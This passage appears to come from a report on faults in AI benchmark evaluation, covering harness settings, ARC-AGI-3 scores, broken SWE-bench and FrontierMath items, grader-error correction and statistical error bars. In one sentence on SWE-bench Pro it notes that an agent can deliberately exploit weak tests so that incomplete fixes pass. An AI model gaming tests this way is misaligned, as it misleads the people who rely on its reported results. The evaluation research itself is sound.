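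### Rankings under one harness

If faults lowered every score equally, rankings would not change. To test this, Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on eight benchmarks with a harness that fixes nine settings as uniformly as each benchmark allows and uses a language model to extract and judge the answers. Nine of the models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark, and Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on every benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, so the order partly reversed. The correlation was close to zero on SecEval and ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 on the other six.

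GPT-5.4 was the exception only because the comparison leaves out its worst fault. The reported rank changes on SecEval match the published scores only if GPT-5.4 started from its repaired score of 81.4%. If it had started from 0.3%, its score under the released settings, it would have risen from last place to first, and all ten models would have moved at least three ranks. The comparison also starts Qwen3.6 from its repaired score on RedSage-Bench.

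On five of the eight benchmarks, changing how responses were generated changed the models' ranking more than changing extraction did, so re-scoring alone would not have been enough.

Berriche and colleagues limit their conclusions to cybersecurity, which they chose partly because its answers often have a fixed structure that makes faults unusually easy to see. They expect that mechanical faults such as short output limits may occur in other fields, but did not test this. Their standard ranking is reasonable but not definitive, because four of the settings behind it have defensible alternatives: the extraction method, the treatment of unreadable answers, partial credit, and the use of written answers instead of probabilities.

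The study also ran each standard configuration only once, so how much the ranks would vary between runs is unknown. It did estimate how much the rank shifts depend on the particular questions by repeatedly drawing random samples of them. Every shift of three or more ranks kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. But this check held the original ranking fixed, so it didn't account for chance in that ranking.

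### Standard settings and tuned settings

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, and an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal.

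The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, and that run cost slightly less than the 62.7% run.

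OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for such settings in July. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again on every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models with these features, so a test without them does not reflect real use. The company has an interest in settings that raise its scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra confirm that they make a large difference.

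ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies. It points out that the harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve them under those conditions. Both runs of Astra could be valid, since they tested the model under different conditions. It scored 62.7% with an interface that its rivals share and 99.9% with its developer's memory features. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

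Comparing models can mislead when their scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

The same dispute arises wherever agents work through a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and controls retries. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, which is made by the model's developer. That difference is 9.5 points, while papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances in models.

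Using the same settings for every model does not guarantee a fair test, as RedSage-Bench's shared stop sequence shows. Tuning the settings can also distort results, because a tester may work harder on one model than on another or fit the settings to the test items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a compromise that seems sound. Testers should always grade responses in the same way, but how far they standardise prompts and inference settings should depend on what they want to learn. The Network also recommends tuning on separate items, and suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result.

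### Signs of a faulty run

The easiest indicator to calculate is the invalid-response rate, the share of responses in which the extraction software finds no answer. It has to be calculated for each model on each test. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), regular expressions failed on 2.6% of the responses of one Llama 3 model (the 8-billion-parameter version) to MMLU, but on 25.2% of its responses to GPQA, a harder science exam. If the rate is high, someone should read the responses, since the model may really have failed to answer. Extraction errors can also occur when the rate is low. On one task, Primus-Merged usually gave explanations or copied out the list of options, and the software took the first letter it found as the answer and counted the response as valid.

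The truncation rate is the share of responses that were cut off. Counting only responses that reached the output limit, as in the constructed example, would have missed the fault in Qwen3.6's run, where a stop sequence cut responses off. Testers should therefore record why each response ended, which many services report. The most informative figure is the share of responses that ended early and contain no answer.

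A tester can also run two extractors on the same responses and count how often they disagree. Berriche and colleagues did this for a task in which models rate the severity of vulnerabilities. One extractor searched only the last line of each response, and the other searched the whole response. They disagreed on 0.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses and 49.5% of Primus-Merged's. They disagreed on only 0.2% of Gemma-4's, but that was because both failed to find an answer in more than 99% of its responses. Leaving out responses where both find nothing keeps these shared failures from lowering the disagreement rate.

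When extractors disagree, someone has to read a sample of the outputs to tell which one is right. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on MMLU when a regular expression extracted the answers, but lost to it when people judged the same task.

Running the test again under a second harness can reveal faults that affect the responses themselves. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its results on 14 benchmarks with those of HELM, an established evaluation suite, for three models that both had tested. It excluded four benchmarks on which the models ranked differently. The outputs confirmed that those scores reflected failure to follow the required format rather than ability. With only three models, though, two similar scores can swap places by chance, and a matching order is weak evidence that both harnesses work. Two harnesses may also share a fault,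 particularly if one reuses code from the other.

Comparison with published scores takes less work, because somebody else has already done the second run. The Network's guide recommends it as a check for degraded serving. The tester runs a small set of items first and investigates any substantial discrepancy. *Evaluation Cards* flags a result when scores from different setups or reporters differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. This rule would flag Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, though both runs may be sound. Published scores can also be wrong. A tester who looks for bugs only when a score is lower than the published one, and stops when the two match, may reproduce somebody else's error.

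These comparisons mean little without a complete list of settings. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of eight benchmarks, 72 in all. Of these, 36 were undefined in the documentation, and another 8 differed between the documentation and the release. The stop sequence was not documented for any benchmark. The researchers recommend publishing a card for every task that gives the exact prompt, inference settings, extraction software, scoring rule and treatment of invalid answers. A complete list makes a run repeatable, but the settings may still suit some models badly. MMLU-CS had the best documentation of the eight, with only one gap, yet its ranking changed most under the standard harness. A list also records only what the tester claims to have used, and separate evidence is needed to prove that claim.

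## Gold labels and graders

A grader may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, even when it receives the complete response. The false-reject rate is the share of correct answers it rejects, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Testers need both rates because false rejects lower a score and false accepts raise it.

### Mistaken labels and ambiguous items

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, but the answer key lists B. Every model that answers C loses a point, and every model that picks B gains one. If a share e of the gold labels is wrong, each question has four options, and a model with true accuracy a spreads its wrong answers evenly, its expected score is

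S = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/3

If 3.3% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 50% loses about 1.1 points, one with a true accuracy of 90% loses about 2.9, and a perfect model scores 96.7%. Label errors therefore lower scores the most near the top of the scale, where developers compete over small differences.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. The confident learning algorithm flagged items whose labels conflicted with a model's confident predictions, and people then checked them. The estimate is a lower bound because the algorithm may have missed other errors. Despite the paper's title, removing or correcting the errors did not change the models' relative rankings.

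An ambiguous item has several defensible answers, but the key accepts only one. For example, a question about the population of Paris could mean the city or the whole metropolitan area. The tester has to reword such an item, accept every defensible answer or drop it, since changing the label doesn't fix the ambiguity. Testers can find candidates with little effort by looking for questions on which several strong models agree with each other but disagree with the key. An expert still has to check them, since models trained on similar text can share a mistake.

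### Software tests that reject good work

In SWE-bench, a model receives a report of a bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. It has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The others check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

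Programmers on those projects wrote the tests to check their own fixes, and the tests often depend on details that the bug report leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two examples. In one, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails with an import error. OpenAI calls such tests too narrow. The other example is of tests that OpenAI calls too wide. The original change repaired three faults in a mathematical function, but the task describes only one of them. Models often repair that fault and then fail the tests for the other two.

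SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude such faults. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500. The new audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%): 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other faults.

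The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Auditing frequent failures is efficient for finding tests that reject correct work but poor for finding tests that accept bad work, because models tend to pass those problems.

If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly request. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly connected it with a later version of the software. The faulty test rewarded contamination, since a model that remembers the original fix can supply details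 that a good programmer could not know. A pass on a nearly impossible item is therefore a warning sign of contamination, although it can also result from a lucky guess.

### Software tests that accept bad work

After abandoning SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models. The flagged tasks were then reviewed in two separate ways. Software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and this review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The engineers formed their own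 opinions before reading the automated analysis, which reduces the risk that they simply agreed with it.

The reviewers found overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, misleading prompts, and tests that covered too little of the requested feature. This last fault lets an incomplete fix pass, and the two reviews differed most on how common it was. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. Weak tests are harder to notice than strict ones because nobody complains when a fix passes. An agent can also exploit them deliberately.

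Scores can exceed 70% even though OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes about 587 tasks, but only 531 are sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. It must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers are right. Some of these passes probably came from weak tests, and others from lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had removed the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June, before the audit appeared.

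Only the flagged tasks received the deeper review, so both counts exclude any faults among the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

### FrontierMath and the errors that reviewers missed

The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software compares that answer with the stored one. The answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A wrong gold answer will therefore usually lower scores, unless a model makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

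Estimates of FrontierMath's error rate have risen a great deal. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the original rate at 7% and adopted 10% as a conservative figure. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review followed, and the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed in the version released on 12 June, a total of 147 of the original 350, or 42%.

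The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark grew in the meantime and the reviews may have defined an error differently. Still, the most plausible explanation for the rise from 5% to 42% is that the early reviewers missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and checking someone else's solution can't be much easier. Random sampling prevents a biased choice of items, but it doesn't correct for errors that reviewers fail to recognise.

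Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the new version but all score higher. This would be expected if the old answer key mainly rejected correct answers. The faults also affected Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that existing models could solve at most 70% of the problems in the three easier tiers, even with many attempts. Epoch AI allowed 10% for errors and concluded that the remaining 20% or so were probably out of reach. With an error rate of 42%, some of those problems were probably faulty rather than too hard. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on the corrected version of the same tiers, but it is also a newer model, so the correction does not explain the whole increase.

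### Computer-use agents and failed runs

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. Their benchmarks usually score them with scripts that check the agent's final answer, the page it reached or the state of the machine. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public runs from five benchmarks, all of which the benchmarks had scored as failures.

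| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). One WebArena script rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. In AssistantBench, an agent searching for a place to eat ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task was a question about the battery of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

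The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it can't be added directly to a score. Suppose an agent has a reported success rate of 40%. The other 60% of its runs count as failures, and if 10.7% of those contain correct work, as in the audit, the agent succeeded in another 6.4% of all its runs. Its true success rate would be 46.4% if the scripts never accepted bad work. The false-reject rate, which is the share of all correct work that the scripts rejected, would be 6.4/46.4, or 13.8%.

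Dong and colleagues did not examine any successes, so the audit gives no false-accept rate. The same scripts might accept enough bad work to offset the correct work they reject. An audit that samples only successes would give no false-reject rate.

The audit's own judgments are uncertain. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people labelled the 74 runs on which the models disagreed plus 30 on which they agreed. Across these 104 runs, the share of verdicts that each reviewer called wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, the number of wrongly rejected runs detected fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6 for the other.

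### Language models as graders

Essays, explanations and summaries have too many acceptable forms to grade by string matching, so testers increasingly have another language model grade them against a set of criteria. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites research in which the accuracy of these graders ranged from near chance to around 80%.

Some errors by model graders are systematic. A grader may favor long answers, the first answer in a pair, or text that resembles its own. A tester can measure the effect of order by presenting each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. A grader's preference for its own style is harder to isolate. A second grader from another developer helps, although the two may share a bias.

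Random grading mistakes add noise and pull every model's score towards the middle. A grader's bias towards a certain style distorts comparisons more, because it favours whichever model writes in that style. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. Testers also use this check to get the figures they need to correct a score.

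### Correcting a score for grader error

Let a be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The false-reject rate is then 1 − s. The accepted answers come from two groups:

- Correct answers make up a share a of the total, and the grader accepts a share s of them, which contributes sa.
- Wrong answers make up a share 1 − a, and the grader accepts a share f of them, which contributes f(1 − a).

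The observed acceptance rate p is their sum:

p = sa + f(1 − a) = f + (s − f)a

Subtracting f and dividing by s − f gives the true accuracy:

a = (p − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers (s = 0.90) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). It accepts 540 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so the measured accuracy is p = 0.56. The formula recovers the true accuracy, (0.56 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.60.

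Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and shows whether an uncorrected score is too high or too low. The two kinds of error cancel out when a = f/(f + 1 − s), which is one third in the example. The grader overrates models whose true accuracy is below that value and underrates those above it.

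If s and f are the same for two models, the expected gap between their raw scores is (s − f) times the true gap. With the values in the example, a true lead of 10 points would appear as 8.5. The better model would still score higher on average, so a grader can produce seriously inaccurate scores and still rank models correctly.

In practice, testers have to estimate s and f from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have judged. Suppose people judge 200 randomly chosen answers from the same model and find that 120 are correct and 80 are wrong. The grader accepts 108 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones, which gives s = 0.90 and f = 0.05. Treating the calibration set as separate from the 1,000 test answers, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

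Var(a) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + a²s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s − f)²

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. The result is 60%, plus or minus 5.7 points at 95% confidence. The 200 human judgments alone would have given plus or minus 6.8 points, so adding 1,000 automatic grades improved the precision only a little. More test answers would help somewhat, but the small calibration set would still limit the precision. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten wrong and ten correct calibration answers, then collecting more of whichever type contributes most to the uncertainty.

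The formula also treats human judgments as correct. If people accept persuasive wrong answers, the corrected score estimates how often people would approve of the model's answers, which may differ from how often those answers are right.

### When the correction fails

The difference s − f, known as Youden's J, measures how well a grader separates correct answers from wrong ones. If s equals f, the grader accepts both at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information about accuracy, and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires s to exceed f.

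A small positive J is also a problem because the formula divides any error in p by J. With s = 0.55 and f = 0.40, J is 0.15, so a 3-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a 20-point error in the estimated accuracy. The estimate can even fall below zero or rise above 100%. The tester then needs a better grader, because no formula can supply the information that the grader missed.

The correction can also fail with a good grader if s and f differ between models. People often measure them once and reuse them, because human judgments are expensive. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can remain sound when the mix of correct and wrong answers changes, as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. A grader that also responds to style does not meet this condition.

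Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 60%, and a tester has measured s = 0.90 and f = 0.05 on its answers. Model B has a true accuracy of 55% but writes confident explanations, so the grader accepts 25% of its wrong answers. Model B's acceptance rate is 0.90 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45, or 60.8%. With model A's values of s and f, the correction formula gives model B an accuracy of 65.6%. Model B appears almost 6 points ahead of model A when it is 5 points behind. The correction increased model B's false lead, which was less than 5 points in the raw scores.

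Fiedler found real cases of this kind. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and used two other models as graders.

| Subject | Grader | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
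| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

In biology, both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a confidently negative estimate for a difference that was really positive. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was less accurate than the raw scores.

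Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. He says that an interval for this difference that includes zero is necessary but not sufficient for using the same error rates for both models. For example, a grader with s = 0.90 and f = 0.05 for one model and s = 0.95 and f = 0.10 for another has a J of 0.85 for both. If the second model has a true accuracy of 60%, its acceptance rate is 61%, and correcting that rate with the first model's error rates would give an estimated accuracy of 65.9%. Testers should therefore compare s and f separately.

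Measuring both rates for every model removes the need for this assumption but requires more human judgments. Fiedler's simulations favour a method called PPI++, which also needs human judgments for each model. It takes the share of calibration answers that people judged correct and adjusts it according to how much the grader's acceptance rate differs between the test answers and the calibration answers. Because PPI++ doesn't divide by J, it works better when the grader is poor.

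Researchers don't always have the data to check whether error rates carry over. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to decide whether pairs of items from different peer reviews are similar. The paper reports s = 61/70 and a false-accept rate of 3/94 on its calibration set, and uses these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs written entirely by people, so the paper assumes that the same rates apply to such pairs and states that this assumption is untested.

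### Measuring label and grader faults

A targeted audit, such as a review of problems that models often fail, helps testers find items to repair. To estimate the label-error rate of a whole benchmark, they need a random sample of all its items, including those that every model passes. They can then report the number of faults with a confidence interval.

A random sample may contain no faults at all, and the rule of three indicates how much that proves. If the true fault rate is q, the chance of drawing n sound items in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q when q is small, the bound is approximately

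q = 3/n

By the rule of three, finding no faults in 100 random items is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 3%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 clean items. In the computer-use audit, none of WorkArena's 24 failures was wrongly scored. The rule gives an upper bound of about 12.5%, so WorkArena's script may be no better than the average of the five. OpenAI could have used the rule to check its filter for SWE-bench Pro. A clean random sample of 100 from the 445 unflagged tasks would have put an upper bound of about 13 tasks on the faults it missed.

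The rule holds only if auditors recognise every fault they see. If they notice only a share d of the faults, the bound becomes 3/(nd). FrontierMath's early reviewers found errors in 5% of the problems they sampled. If the real rate was already 42%, they noticed about one fault in eight, and at that detection rate even 300 apparently clean items would be consistent with a fault rate of 8%. Auditors can estimate d by adding items with known errors to the sample and counting how many are caught, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

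The simplest indicator for a grader is how often it agrees with people, but this can be very misleading. If 90% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so this grader would score 0. In the computer-use audit, the two language models agreed on 92.7% of their verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. The two human groups agreed on 85.6%, with a kappa of 0.59, but their sample deliberately included every case on which the models disagreed. Even a high kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient, so testers should also publish its false-accept and false-reject rates.

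Testers can also give the grader answers they know to be right or wrong. Dong and colleagues recommend testing scoring scripts with both valid and invalid solutions. Running only the official solution is not enough. The `get_annotation` test accepts the official fix, but solutions from several programmers working independently from the task description would probably have shown that the test is too strict. Deliberately incomplete solutions show whether the tests are too weak.

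Once someone has corrected the labels or the grader, testers can rescore the stored responses and check whether the models' ranking changes. The ranking did not change after the label corrections of 2021, and models ranked similarly on the corrected version of FrontierMath. A stable ranking is reassuring for anyone who only wants to choose the best model, but it is weak evidence that the original test was sound, because a faulty grader usually preserves the order if its errors affect all models alike. It also doesn't help someone decide whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 80%, because that depends on the score itself. A change in ranking is more informative, since it suggests that the faults affected some models more than others, unless their scores were nearly equal to begin with.

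## Repeated use of a test, selective reporting and sampling error

A score depends partly on luck, even with new items, a sound harness and a perfect grader. The model might have done better on another set of similar questions, and it may answer the same question differently when asked again. A publisher who tests many versions of a model can also benefit from this luck by reporting only the highest score.

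### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error then estimates how far the score typically lands from the model's accuracy on the whole supply. For n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, and a score of p, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

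A score of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 55.7% to 64.3%. If testers repeated the procedure with new samples of questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

*evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, notes that every method in the library is decades old, yet researchers have largely reported language model scores without error bars.

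### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A answers 300 of 500 questions correctly (60%) and model B answers 280 (56%). If each model had answered a separate sample of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 3.1 points. The 95% interval for the four-point gap would run from −2.1 to +10.1, which is compatible with no difference.

But both models answered the same questions. Say that both were right on 260 of them, only A was right on b = 40, and only B was right on c = 20. The questions on which they agree don't favour either model, so a paired comparison uses the other 60:

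SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

This comes to 1.5 points, and the interval shrinks to between +1.0 and +7.0. The same scores are now reasonable evidence that A is better. Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so a difficult sample lowers both scores. In the example, the correlation between the two models' results is about 0.76.

A reader with only the two published scores can't do this calculation. Miller suggests that publishers report the correlation r along with the scores, since the paired standard error also equals √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B).

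Miller also calculates that a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 and no randomness in the models' answers. Many real comparisons would therefore need more questions.

### Related questions and repeated runs

Questions that belong together carry less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, the reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, where s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score:

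SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum covers every pair of different questions from the same cluster, counted in both orders. On results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error for DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

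Such mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, the correct standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times larger than those reported.

Running the model several times on each question reduces the part of the error that comes from randomness in its answers. It does nothing about the choice of questions. If x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and the tester averages K answers per question, the variance of the score is

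[Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))/K]/n

In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6. Going from one run to two cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Testers sometimes lower the temperature to get steadier answers. Miller advises against this because it changes the model under test. If a model answers a true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time at normal temperature, it will always answer correctly at temperature zero, and if it answers correctly 40% of the time, it will always answer incorrectly. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly at normal temperature are spread evenly between one third and 1, lowering the temperature to zero raises the average score from 67% to 75%, even though the model has not improved.

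Repeated runs also show whether a model fails the same tasks each time. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, points out that of two agents with equal accuracy, one may always fail the same tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails different tasks on every run. The researchers use five runs per task and advise against presenting a single run as proof of reliable ability.

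### Two meanings of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

A publisher who reports 60% may mean accuracy on those 500 questions or on all questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. Their estimates are often nearly the same, but they need different intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy.

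The table applies Miller's evenly spread case to a test of 500 questions.

| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 points |

With enough runs, a tester could show beyond doubt that one model scores higher than another on a given set of questions and still not know which would score higher on new ones. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says this can happen with real pairs of models. It also warns that the usual formula gives intervals for benchmark accuracy that are too wide.

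The main addition in AI 800-3 is the use of generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple one for right-or-wrong answers is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The fitting procedure treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution and estimates their spread. Keller and colleagues applied this approach to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The approach's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower intervals.

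The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution, and disappears if those assumptions are badly wrong. The analyst can check some of them against the data.

Mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. On the penguin task, their results varied more from question to question but were more consistent on any one question. The difficulty estimates from mixed models can also point to bad questions. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty levels that the question writers had assigned, possibly because people and models struggle with different questions or because the writers' labels were poor.

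### Picking the best of several results

All these intervals assume that the publisher would have reported the score whatever it was. Suppose instead that a developer tests 10 variants of a model on 500 items, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and publishes the highest score. Some variants will be lucky, and the developer picks the luckiest. For k equally good variants, the average excess is approximately

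excess = c_k × SE × √(1 − ρ)

The constant c_k is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors. For k = 10, c_k is 1.54. If the errors are independent, the best of the 10 variants scores about 1.54 × 2.2 = 3.4 points too high on average.

Errors are rarely independent, because the variants answer the same items. An easy set of items raises all their scores together, which doesn't help the developer choose between them. Only a share 1 − ρ of the error variance affects the choice, where ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors. The excess is proportional to the square root of this share, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it compared with independent errors.

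| Variants tried | Excess, independent errors | Excess, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |

The excess grows slowly after the first few variants, so even a modest search produces much of it. Selecting the best result also makes its confidence interval less reliable. A 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true accuracy for a single result, but a 22% chance for the best of 10 independent results.

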